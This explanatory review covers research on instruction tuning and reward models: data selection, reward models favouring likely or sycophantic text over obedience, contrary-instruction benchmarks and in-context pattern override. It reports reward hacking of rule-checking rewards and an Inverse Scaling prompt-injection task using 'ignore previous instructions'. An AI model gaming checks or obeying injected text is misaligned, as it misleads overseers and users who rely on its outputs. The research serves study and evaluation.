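If variety matters more than quantity, a small and well-chosen dataset should be enough. LIMA's 1,000 examples are the best-known case for this, and they inspired many methods for picking the best part of a large dataset. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* compares five such methods, each of which could keep at most 10% of the data. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), which uses the same two datasets, gives their full sizes as 52,002 examples for Alpaca-GPT4 and 70,000 for WizardLM. So the subsets had up to about 5,200 and 7,000 examples, several times as many as LIMA. These are their IFEval scores, averaged over the strict and loose versions:

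| Base model and dataset | Full dataset | Best of the five subsets | Worst of the five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8% | 42.4% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WizardLM | about 53% | 52.1% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7% | 38.4% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B, WizardLM | 50.9% | 48.5% | 47.8% |

The full datasets did better on IFEval but not on answer quality. When GPT-4.1-mini judged answers from the Llama models tuned on Alpaca-GPT4, the best method's win rate against the full dataset was 21.5 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Its advantage was largest with about 15% of the data and shrank slightly as the researchers added more.

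This is compatible with LIMA's findings, because the people who compared LIMA's answers with GPT-4's were also judging overall quality. But the IFEval scores are evidence against the stronger claim that 1,000 examples are enough for precise instructions, since even sets five to seven times that size, which researchers had picked for quality, were not enough.

The string experiments suggest how both results could be true. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the instructions in Alpaca-GPT4 set a checkable requirement, each a different one. The full dataset then has about 1,040 of them, and a random tenth has about 104. If the thresholds from the string task applied, the full dataset would have just enough for a model to generalise, and the tenth would have far too few. The other 98% of either dataset would still teach the model to write good answers. The real scores fell by a few points instead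 of collapsing, but a pretrained model starts with some ability to follow requirements, and some of IFEval's 25 types are more familiar to it than others.

The researchers did not run IFEval on a model trained on a random tenth of the data, so the comparison can't show whether the subsets did worse because they were small or because they were less varied. This baseline matters because selection methods often fail to do consistently better than random subsets, as Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found in *Chasing Random*. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports much the same for datasets of a million examples or more, and concludes that variety matters more than quality when selecting data. A random subset also keeps unusual instructions at their original rate, whereas a method that selects typical, helpful examples may discard them. The best method in the comparison excluded near-duplicates,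 but it identified them by embedding, so it might have treated the two instructions about the sky as duplicates and dropped the one about commas.

Developers have mostly not relied on small datasets. According to Ivison and colleagues, the tuning sets for widely used models contain from 300,000 to several million examples.

A small dataset may still work if its examples are full of requirements. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 examples from experts, each with a detailed list of criteria. On similar tasks outside the training set, the share of criteria the model met rose by 15.5 percentage points. Its score on another benchmark, which tests whether models keep to instructions over several turns of a conversation, rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training example had only one turn.

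That is a large gain from fewer examples than LIMA used. However, the training used reinforcement learning with a reward for each criterion met, so the result does not apply directly to instruction tuning. Judging by the model's name, Alibaba had also already trained this version to follow instructions. The 900 examples also contained more than 900 criteria. If each had five, the model would have practised on 4,500.

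## What models learn in place of the instruction

Training on more kinds of instruction rules out some shortcuts, but ordinary instruction data leaves a large one open however many topics it covers. Nearly every good response in such data follows the instruction, but it is usually also helpful, accurate and similar to what people often write. Training rewards the response as a whole, so a model can learn to produce these other qualities instead of learning to follow the instruction.

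Take the quiz question about the planet nearest the Sun. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on thousands of such questions, all of which ask for the correct option, and rewards it for preferring Mercury to Venus. At least three rules fit the data perfectly:

| Rule | Choice if the prompt asks for the correct option | Choice if it asks for a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the response that obeys the instruction | Mercury | Venus |
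| Prefer the accurate response | Mercury | Mercury |
| Prefer the likelier text | Mercury | Mercury |

A million more questions of the same kind would not distinguish between the rules, because the rules differ only on prompts that the data leaves out. The examples underdetermine what the model learns, so the outcome depends on something else, such as what the model already represents after pretraining.

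Researchers have had opposite expectations about what instruction tuning teaches a model. Some expected a little tuning to bring out a concept of following instructions that the model already has from pretraining, which it would then apply to instructions of every kind. InstructGPT encouraged this view by doing well on Spanish and programming instructions, which were rare in its tuning data. Others expected the model to learn whichever feature is most salient among those that correlate with following instructions in the tuning data. A pretrained model presumably also has features for accuracy, politeness and typical phrasing, and nothing in the data favours obedience over them. Clymer and colleagues cite earlier research in which preference models often ranked a wrong response above a right one because the wrong one was longer.

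The difference matters most for tasks that people can't check. Anybody can judge whether a shopping list makes a healthy meal, but few people could judge a plan for a major advance in AI safety research. A developer might therefore train a reward model on the tasks people can judge and rely on it for the rest. This could work if the model has learned to reward following instructions, but if it has learned to reward what people typically write or approve of, its scores could be wrong on the tasks people can't check, and nobody would notice.

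### Misleading prompts and missing definitions

The first warning was that models did well even with the wrong instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick changed the question but kept the same task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, the model had to decide whether "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" follows from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet."

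The researchers wrote more than 30 templates to put around the two sentences. Some contained the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?", and some contained a wrong one, such as whether the text was sports news. Others contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, or added no words. The researchers trained several models on up to 256 examples with each template, gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt instead, and compared the models' accuracy across templates.

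Models, including GPT-3, learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. Misleading questions slowed learning in some models and made no clear difference in others. Models usually did much worse using templates with no added words.

These results are less damning than they seem. If a prompt asks about sports news but every training answer depends on whether the second sentence follows from the first, a model does best to learn to ignore the question. A person would presumably do the same after enough corrections, though Webson and Pavlick would expect the misleading question to slow a person down.

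The test without any examples is better evidence. T0++, the version of T0 tuned on the most datasets, scored 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?" and the same with a proper question. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ had apparently answered the question that usually goes with such a pair of sentences.

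However, T0++ was also the only model to show a significant difference between the proper templates and every other category, in this same test. T0 versions tuned on fewer datasets showed fewer such differences. More instruction tuning may therefore have made the model more sensitive to the question, even though some absurd questions still worked well.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the training data instead. They used a collection of 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. In one experiment they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the list of permitted labels and removed the definitions of most other tasks entirely. In another they kept the definition but replaced the worked example with a correctly formatted one that had the wrong answer.

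A 770-million-parameter model trained and tested with stripped-down task definitions did almost as well as one given the full definitions. Wrong worked examples did almost no harm with up to 50 training items per task, and only a little with 200.

Kung and Peng investigated where the gains came from by adding a baseline that picked one of the permitted labels at random. It scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. Tuning on a single item per task raised the model's score from 12.78% to 43%, and the share of its answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Nearly all of the improvement in score could therefore have come from learning to answer with a permitted label. With 200 items per task the score reached 52%, so the model did eventually learn something more.

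The prompts with stripped definitions still contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. The experiment therefore shows that the definition was redundant alongside the examples, but not that a model would ignore a definition given without them. Kung and Peng's follow-up suggests that a model with broader training would use the definition. They removed the definitions from the prompts of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Its score on written answers, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Its accuracy on classification fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%.

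In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) deleted different parts of task definitions and found that performance dropped substantially only when they removed the description of the output, especially the labels. An automatic procedure could cut 60% of the tokens without lowering performance. So the models did use the instructions, but mainly the part that described the possible answers.

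### Judging responses under 69 changes of task

These experiments varied the wording but kept the rewarded answer the same. GENIES, a study by Clymer and colleagues, includes many cases where the response that obeys the instruction differs from the one with the qualities that usually accompany obedience.

They built reward models from LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, by replacing its last layer with a new one that outputs a single number. This number, r(x, y), is the score for response y to instruction x. The probability that the model prefers the first of two responses is

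$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

The researchers tuned the model on about 650 pairs from one dataset, the source, and tested it on another, the target. They did this for 69 source-target combinations, each a different distribution shift. Most are large shifts in, for instance, the subject, language or difficulty of the questions. The rest are probes, each designed to reveal a particular wrong rule.

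Clymer and colleagues report a measure they call elicitation, which, like the IFFR, allows for what the model can't do:

$$\text{El}=\frac{S}{T}$$

Elicitation is S divided by T, where S is the model's accuracy on the target task after tuning on the source, and T is the best accuracy the same model can reach when tuned on examples of the target task. If a model gets 60% after tuning on the source and could get 80%, its elicitation is 75%. Guessing between two responses gives S = 50%, so when T is close to 100%, an elicitation of about 50% is no better than chance.

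Elicitation was often high on the large but ordinary shifts. A model tuned to judge Python programs reached 87% on questions about US history and 96% on programs in a version of Python with altered rules. Tuning on easy pattern puzzles gave 75% on much harder ones. On their own, these results could suggest that 650 examples had brought out a general concept of following instructions.

The probes suggest otherwise. In one set, the prompt offers a reward for disobeying. The request to name a barking animal without using capitals is a simplified version, and the full prompt mentions $100 for using capitals. Another set asks for wrong answers to science questions. Clymer and colleagues report that a model tuned on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient responses in the first set. They also found that reward models favoured accurate answers when the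 prompt asked for inaccurate ones.

These two failures differ in size, as a second measure from the paper shows. Differential elicitation is

$$\text{DE}=\frac{S-Z}{T}$$

where Z is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the likelier text. For the prompts with a reward, the paper gives DE = 0.02, Z = 48% and T = 92%, which puts S at about 50%. The model was guessing. The offer of $100 stopped it from reliably preferring obedience, but did not make it reliably prefer disobedience.

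For the requests for wrong answers, DE = −0.09, Z = 18% and T = 95%, so S is about 10%. The model therefore chose the right answer about nine times in ten when asked for a wrong one. It gave the requested wrong answer even less often than the rule that ignores instructions and picks the likelier text. One plausible reason is that the correct answer was always the one rewarded on exam questions in its tuning data.

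Models that had done well on the ordinary shifts were not safe from these failures either. These are some of the combinations that Clymer and colleagues tested to check this:

| Tuned on | Tested on | Picking the likelier text | Tuned model | Tuned on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | Requests for wrong answers | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| Python programs | Questions with common misconceptions | 41% | 59% | 94% |
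| Maths problems | Rewards for disobeying | 48% | 46% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Puzzles that people tend to get wrong | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | A test of sycophancy | 52% | 94% | 97% |

The last column shows that the model could learn to make these distinctions when its training data required them. The choice of source made a large difference. The 42% in the first row is far better than the 10% reported above, even though Python programs have nothing to do with requests for wrong answers. The last row is an outright success, which no simple explanation of the failures would have predicted.

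### The preference for likely text

Clymer and colleagues noticed that the tuned models tended to fail on the same examples as the rule that picks the more likely text. The rule uses the untuned LLaMA model to compute the average log-probability of each response's tokens given the instruction, which is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, and picks the response with the higher average. Averaging removes the advantage that shorter responses had in Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test.

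The reward model picked the likelier text, as this rule does, on 70% of the target examples and gave the right verdict on 66%, so it predicted which text was likelier slightly better than it judged instruction following. Its agreement with the rule is too high to be a coincidence. If the rule were right 60% of the time, say, and its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the two would agree on 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40, or about 53% of examples.

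The result is odd because a reward model has no built-in preference for likely text, unlike a text generator, which starts out producing it. The reward model's new last layer starts with random values, so if the researchers had swapped the labels for good and bad responses, the model would have learned the opposite preferences.

How well tuning on the source generalised to a target correlated strongly with how well the likely-text rule did on that target (r = 0.7). This doesn't seem to be because LLaMA finds questions with unlikely text too hard. It did nearly perfectly on most targets after tuning on them, and its performance after that tuning hardly correlated with how well tuning on the source generalised (r < 0.07).

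A second explanation is that models learned in training to pick the likelier response, because it was usually correct, and kept doing so on the target datasets. There are more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so a wrong answer is often harder to predict. In the source datasets for the ordinary shifts, picking the likelier response was correct 78% of the time. If this explanation were right, models should have copied more of this strategy's mistakes on the targets when it had worked better on the source, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.2).

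The researchers then tried sources in which the likelier response was usually wrong. A model that had learned to use likelihood as a cue should have favoured unlikely text, and so done worst on the targets where the likely-text rule did best. Instead, the correlation disappeared. This is evidence against the cue explanation but doesn't refute it, because many of these sources were narrow. In the sycophancy data, for example, the good responses often shared the same words, which were easier to learn than likelihood.

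The third explanation is that the model learned features such as a helpful or agreeable manner because they are common in web text and therefore salient after pretraining. Responses with these features also tend to be likely, so the model would often agree with the likely-text rule without using likelihood itself. This would explain why the agreement depended so little on the source data. But the researchers did not measure how salient any feature was, and they describe their evidence for this explanation as weak. A better test would need a broad source dataset in which the unlikely responses were the good ones and no repeated words distinguished them from the others.

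Among models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger models did better on the ordinary shifts but, on average, no better on the probes. Their mistakes also overlapped more with the mistakes the likely-text rule would make.

Clymer and colleagues also looked for a concept of instruction following inside the model. Their most successful method, Mass Mean Shift, averaged the model's internal activations over good responses and over bad ones, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction for judging new responses. On 15 of the hardest shifts, its differential elicitation averaged 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary tuning and a ceiling of about 48%. On 6 of the 15, it did little or no better than guessing. So if LLaMA has a single concept of instruction following, these methods did not reliably find it. High scores after tuning on a target don't show that it has one either,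 because the model could be using a separate cue for each target.

### How far these findings reach

GENIES tests how well models judge responses, which can differ from how well they write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single valid route. Models that generate text also fail on contrary instructions, but their failure rates need to be measured separately.

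The models in GENIES date from 2023 and were tuned on only 650 examples. ChatGPT wrote many of the datasets, although a student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 93.8% of the labels. These limitations make the results weaker evidence about what a current reward model has learned, but the results are still good evidence that high scores on distant tasks need not come from a concept of obedience.

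Later tests of reward models partly update the earlier findings. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 160 prompts with a precise instruction, such as to answer without the letter "u". Each prompt comes with four responses, only one of which follows the instruction, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also checked by hand that following the instruction had not made the response worse in other ways.

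The 21 leading models in their results picked the response that followed the instruction between 35% and 66% of the time. On another part of the benchmark, where the bad responses strayed from the request or failed to answer it properly, the same models scored between 80% and 98%. They were evidently much better at judging whether a response addressed the request than whether it kept to the details, the difference illustrated by the egg yolk and moons of Jupiter examples.

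Progress is possible without a larger model, though. Two of the reward models, both from Skywork, use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the older one scored 42.5% on the precise instructions while the newer one scored 66.3%.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) removed more of the cues that a judge might use in place of the instruction. All the responses to each instruction came from the same model, so they were similar in style and quality of writing. Programs checked the requirements they could, and people checked the rest. One response counted as better than another only if it met every requirement that the other met, and at least one more.

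The researchers scored judges by how well their rankings matched these preferences, using Kendall's correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a score of 0.2 means about 60% of pairs were in the right order. No dedicated reward model scored above 0.2. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge, scored 0.609 (about 80% of pairs), and people scored 0.755 (about 88%).

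General models also did better when they checked requirements one at a time than when they compared whole responses. This makes sense if other qualities of a response can outweigh the requirements in an overall verdict. But the judges were much better at confirming that a response met a requirement than at noticing a violation. About three-quarters of the requirements in the data were met, so "yes" was usually correct.

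### What fills the gap

None of these benchmarks shows which features the reward models use instead. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced one influence on reward models' scores to the base model, although they studied values and not instruction following. They had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words such as "love", and those built on Llama words such as "freedom". The pretrained models' probabilities for such words differed in the same direction.

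To rule out differences in training, the researchers trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same 77,000 preferences with the same settings. The gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In further experiments, more than 100,000 preferences seemed enough to close most of the gap, but a Qwen-based model still differed from the other two after 100,000.

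This supports the general idea behind GENIES, that pretraining helps determine what a model learns where the tuning data leaves it open. It also shows that the likelihood of text can influence a reward model even though the last layer starts from random values. But it doesn't show which of the two remaining explanations is right. A Gemma model might favour "love" because it has learned to reward likely words, or because related features were already salient in it.

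The way a model computes its score matters too. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that add a new last layer, as in GENIES, with ones that use the change in a response's log-probability during training:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and β is a constant. The two kinds started from the same model and used the same data and loss, so the differences in what they learned must have come from their design. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, the models with a new last layer usually scored them more accurately. The models without the new layer depended more on the particular tokens, so raising the score of one response could leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. On new subjects such as maths and code, however, the models without the new layer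 did as well or better.

A developer who distrusts reward models can replace them with programs that check verifiable constraints. These programs don't reward a pleasant style, but they reward any response that passes the checks, including answers like "Blue blue blue". *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that responses with high scores from such programs can fail to answer the request at all. It attributes the problem to a reward that leaves out how likely the response would be given the request alone, and it adjusts the program's reward according to that likelihood. A preference for likely text is useful again here because it helps check whether the response still answers the request.

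In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to write documents that follow an outline, with separate requirements for particular sections. They scored each document itself as well as how well it met the requirements. They found that these models were much less prone to this kind of cheating than models trained on a common set of simple constraints.

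## Instructions that conflict with the usual answer or the surrounding text

A model that has learned to prefer accurate answers or likely text will look obedient as long as its instructions ask for those things. The difference shows only when an instruction asks for something other than the default answer. To see why, take one input with two possible responses, the default answer and an obedient alternative. Let D be the default's lead, meaning the natural logarithm of how many times as likely it is as the obedient response when the prompt leaves the instruction out. Let I be how far the instruction shifts the balance towards obedience. With the instruction in the prompt,

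$$\ln\frac{p(\text{obedient response})}{p(\text{default answer})}=I-D$$

so the obedient response is the likelier one only if I is greater than D.

In the invented example of Jupiter's moons, commas were 200 times as likely as semicolons without the instruction and 4 times as likely with it. D was therefore ln 200, or about 5.3, and I was ln 50, or about 3.9. The instruction reduced the ratio by a factor of 50, but commas were still more likely. If the prompt had asked for commas, the model would have written them even with an I of zero, so its success would not have shown that the instruction had any effect.

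An instruction can conflict with a habit stored in the model's parameters, such as giving the right answer to a quiz question or finishing a famous saying. It can also conflict with a pattern in the prompt, such as a conversation in which every earlier reply was in French. Larger models have become much better at overriding stored habits, but the evidence on overriding patterns in the prompt is far less encouraging.

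### Computing the failure rate

Farajidizaji and Raina's IFFR measures how often stored habits win. Let y be the correct answer to a question, $\hat y_n$ the model's answer under the normal instruction and $\hat y_c$ its answer under the contrary one. Then

$$\text{IFFR}=P(\hat y_c=y\mid \hat y_n=y)=\frac{|\{\hat y_n=y\}\cap\{\hat y_c=y\}|}{|\{\hat y_n=y\}|}$$

The vertical bars in the fraction stand for the number of questions. Here are ten invented multiple-choice questions:

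| Question | Correct option | Answer when asked for the correct option | Answer when asked for a wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | Failure |
| 2 | A | A | A | Failure |
| 3 | D | D | C | Success |
| 4 | C | C | C | Failure |
| 5 | A | A | B | Success |
| 6 | B | B | B | Failure |
| 7 | D | D | D | Failure |
| 8 | C | C | A | Success |
| 9 | A | C | C | Left out |
| 10 | B | D | B | Left out |

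The model answers eight questions correctly under the normal instruction and repeats the correct answer to five of them under the contrary instruction, so its IFFR is 5/8, or 62.5%. The formula excludes questions 9 and 10 because the model answered them incorrectly under the normal instruction. If they were included, question 9 would count as following the contrary instruction and question 10 as ignoring it, even though a model that believes D is correct could choose B while trying to give a wrong answer.

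### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They used three tasks, each with three datasets and three wordings of the instruction. In the first task, the contrary instruction asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the second, the model had to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, for example "negative" for a glowing film review. In the third, it had to solve a short arithmetic problem and return twice the answer. These are the average IFFRs for six of the nine datasets:

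| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72% | 97.97% | 80.74% | 25.09% | 4.15% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.75% | 92.06% | 36.06% | 20.06% | 0.53% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57% | 84.14% | 36.83% | 49.92% | 8.63% |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67% | 94.06% | 32.54% | 57.29% | 2.38% |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.83% | 24.21% | 25.23% | 4.19% | 5.61% |
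| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69% | 21.51% | 19.91% | 5.19% | 17.73% |

The smallest model almost always reported the true sentiment when asked for the opposite. The largest did so less than a tenth of the time, and it chose the correct science answer in about 1 in 190 cases when told not to. Both of the largest model's rates are far below chance.

The fall is not smooth, though, as the 2B model did worse than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice datasets. Lucky guesses may explain some of this. A weak model gets more of its right answers by luck, and on those questions a small change in the prompt could easily change the letter it chooses, which the IFFR counts as obedience. The results for the middle sizes also depended heavily on wording. On the financial news, the 9B model's rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have mostly obeyed at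 least one of them and mostly ignored another.

The clearest exception is MultiArith. The 27B model solved 97% of its 180 problems when asked normally, but when told to double the answer, it gave the original answer more than three times as often as the 9B model. Results here also varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that increasing model size reduces the tendency to fall back on the familiar task but does not eliminate it.

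The arithmetic scores need more care than the others. The 2B model's rate of 21.51% is based on only about 11 problems per wording, because that is how many MultiArith problems it solved under the normal instruction. The IFFR also counts every answer except the original one as a success. If the original answer is 12 and the new instruction calls for 24, a model that returns 26 still passes.

For the other two tasks, which cover six of the nine datasets, the researchers read the answer from the model's probabilities for a single token, so the model had to work out the correct answer and choose a different one without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons in text before it answers, and a user who left it on might see fewer failures. Since all five models share one design and one training recipe, the comparison isolates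 the effect of size well but doesn't show whether another developer's models would improve in the same way.

### Larger models on harder instructions

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested models up to fifteen times as large as the largest Qwen3.5 in that study and got much worse results. It took questions from five existing tests of knowledge and reasoning and asked for an altered version of the answer, such as the correct answer written backwards or in alternating capitals, the correct answer plus one, or only the wrong options, listed in order. A response counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from details such as surrounding spaces and quotation marks. Unlike in the Qwen3.5 experiments, the prompts told the models to reason first.

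| Model | Score when asked for the correct letter | Average loss with altered answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36% | 33 points | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 31 points | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 30 points | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 83% | 34 points | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 29 points | 36.2% |

Larger models lost about as many points as smaller ones. They kept a bigger share of their score mainly because they started with a higher one.

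These numbers are consistent with the low IFFRs because a model passes the IFFR test if it avoids the default answer, whereas in KCIF it must also produce exactly the right replacement. Some replacements, such as a word spelt backwards, are hard for a model that processes text as tokens. The reference score covers only the original question, so the drop in score combines failures to follow the instruction with failures of skill. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

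Some of the instructions took almost no skill to follow, however. When the prompt asked for the text of the correct option instead of its letter, GPT-4o lost only 4 points, but Qwen2.5-14B lost 20. Murthy and colleagues saw models ignore this instruction and still answer with letters. When the instruction was to add one to a numerical answer, GPT-4o lost 32 points. The addition itself can't have caused much of that, though questions with numerical answers may have been harder than average, which would explain some of the loss. A program sorted the errors by type, and the strongest models made fewer errors of knowledge but still made many in following the instruction.

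KCIF also tests instructions that apply only under a condition, such as adding one if the answer is a number and otherwise printing the answer unchanged. If the answer is "Paris", the instruction should make no difference, but models of every size scored roughly 5 to 20% lower on such questions than when they simply had to print the answer. Models failed in the opposite way in Zhang and colleagues' string experiments, where they ignored rules that did apply.

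### Famous quotations and negated questions

A few years ago, larger models often did worse than smaller ones when an instruction conflicted with a learned pattern. *Inverse Scaling* collected 11 tasks of roughly this kind through a public contest. In one of them, Memo Trap, the prompt contains an instruction to write a quotation ending in "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model must choose between "heavy" and "fonder". In most of the model families tested, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger.

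A larger model can follow the instruction less often even if the instruction affects it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model makes "fonder" 1,000 times as likely as "heavy" without the instruction, so that D is 6.9, and that the instruction's effect I is 5. The model then writes "heavy" about 13% of the time. A larger model has learned the saying better and makes "fonder" 100,000 times as likely without the instruction, which raises D to 11.5. If I rises to 9, the instruction has nearly twice the effect on the logarithmic scale, but the larger model writes "heavy" only about 8% of the time. Size strengthens both the habit and the response to the instruction, and performance falls when D rises by more than I.

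Negation produced a similar result. For the NeQA task, the researchers inserted "not" into ordinary questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". The smallest models answered roughly at random. Many larger ones did worse than random, because they had learned to connect beagles with dogs but not to account for the "not".

Tuning did not always help. Another task told models to repeat a sentence exactly, including any spelling mistake. Larger models tended to correct the mistake, and this tendency was stronger in two model families that had been trained further to be more helpful. Such training presumably also rewards correct spelling, which would make models more likely to correct the mistake despite the instruction.

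Whether these trends have reversed depends on how strictly one defines a reversal. Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, began to improve again at the largest sizes on 7 of the 11 tasks. These include Memo Trap, NeQA and the repetition of spelling mistakes, but on those three the largest PaLM was still less accurate than the smallest. GPT-4 did well on several of the other tasks, but on Memo Trap it scored below random choice and below every GPT-3 model. GPT-4 is the newest model in that comparison, so the decline on quotations had not clearly reversed by 2023, and the results don't show how current models would do. The low IFFRs of the 27B Qwen3.5 make an improvement likely, though the habit of giving a quiz answer may be weaker than that of completing a proverb.

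### Repeated answers earlier in the conversation

A prompt can also contain a pattern that conflicts with its instruction. In another *Inverse Scaling* task, models had to complete a series of six symbols that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly. The prompt gave the first five as A, B, A, B, A, so the correct answer was another A, although the pattern would continue with B. All the models did poorly. Among the larger ones, only two versions of GPT-4 and some GPT-3 models with further tuning got any right.

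The surrounding text may also contain a conflicting instruction. In a task on prompt injection, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them. One sentence said to ignore previous instructions and list the seven dwarves. Models improved with size up to a point and then got worse, because the larger ones began to follow the instruction inside the sentence. A model can get better at following instructions in general without getting better at recognising which of two instructions has priority.

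In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured the effect of repeated examples more systematically. The user's first message gave an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to answer every question with "USA", and then asked an ordinary factual question. The researchers wrote the assistant's first N replies themselves, all of them "EU", and the model then answered a new question on its own. They varied N from 1 to 50 and ran 35 conversations for each value.

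Five of the instructions required a fixed word or phrase, as in this example. Eight others required a full response, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier replies were in French, or a program in JavaScript when they were in Python. The table gives the share of responses that followed the instruction, averaged over all values of N, and the first tested N at which the share was 50% or less.

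| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Fixed phrase: half or less at | Full response: average | Full response: half or less at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
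| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

For some models, one or two wrong replies overrode an instruction as simple as "always answer USA". Every model became much less obedient in at least some conditions as the number of wrong replies grew, although Llama 3.3 still gave the fixed phrase 95% of the time after 50 wrong replies.

Size does not explain the differences. With fixed phrases, the larger Gemma and the larger Qwen3 did worse than their smaller versions, and the two Llamas differ by 10 points despite being the same size. Across all 13 models, scores on a hard science test and on a benchmark of precise instructions did not predict how well the models followed the instruction with fixed phrases. With full responses, the correlation with the instruction-following benchmark was moderate (r = 0.55) and just short of statistical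 significance. Size has therefore made a large difference to whether a model can override a stored habit once, but in this experiment it made no consistent difference to whether a model could resist a pattern in the conversation.

Training seems to matter more. Camassa and Shiller compared one OLMo model at three stages of training. With instruction tuning alone, the model gave the instructed phrase 43% of the time after a single wrong reply. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 85%. But by 16 wrong replies both rates had fallen to zero, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brought no improvement.

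### Combined habits and patterns

An assistant's trained habits can reinforce or oppose the pattern in the surrounding text. If the instruction is to answer "I love being helpful" and the earlier replies are "I hate being helpful", the habits favour the instruction. If the phrases are swapped, both the habits and the pattern work against it. Camassa and Shiller tested both this pair and "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Averaged over the two pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when it matched the model's training and 6% when it did not. The gap was far smaller for most of the other models, and was one percentage point for Llama 3.3.

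A benchmark that only includes instructions to write agreeable or true statements could therefore greatly overstate how well a model like Opus 4.6 resists a pattern. The low score may partly come from values its developer intended, since a developer may not want an assistant to insist that the earth is flat. The gap still shows that how well the model follows an instruction depends on the instruction's content.

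Most models also resisted the pattern better when they had to write a full response than when they had to repeat a phrase. Full responses require the model to deal with the question, and they also vary from one turn to the next. To test which difference matters, Camassa and Shiller ran two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities" after a series of replies that all read "economics". This requires reading the question, but average obedience was 43%, close to the 39% for the "USA" instruction. In the other, the model had to ignore the questions and write a few sentences on a set topic, and obedience was 57% to 69%. Varied responses therefore seem to help models follow the instruction, while having to read the question adds little.

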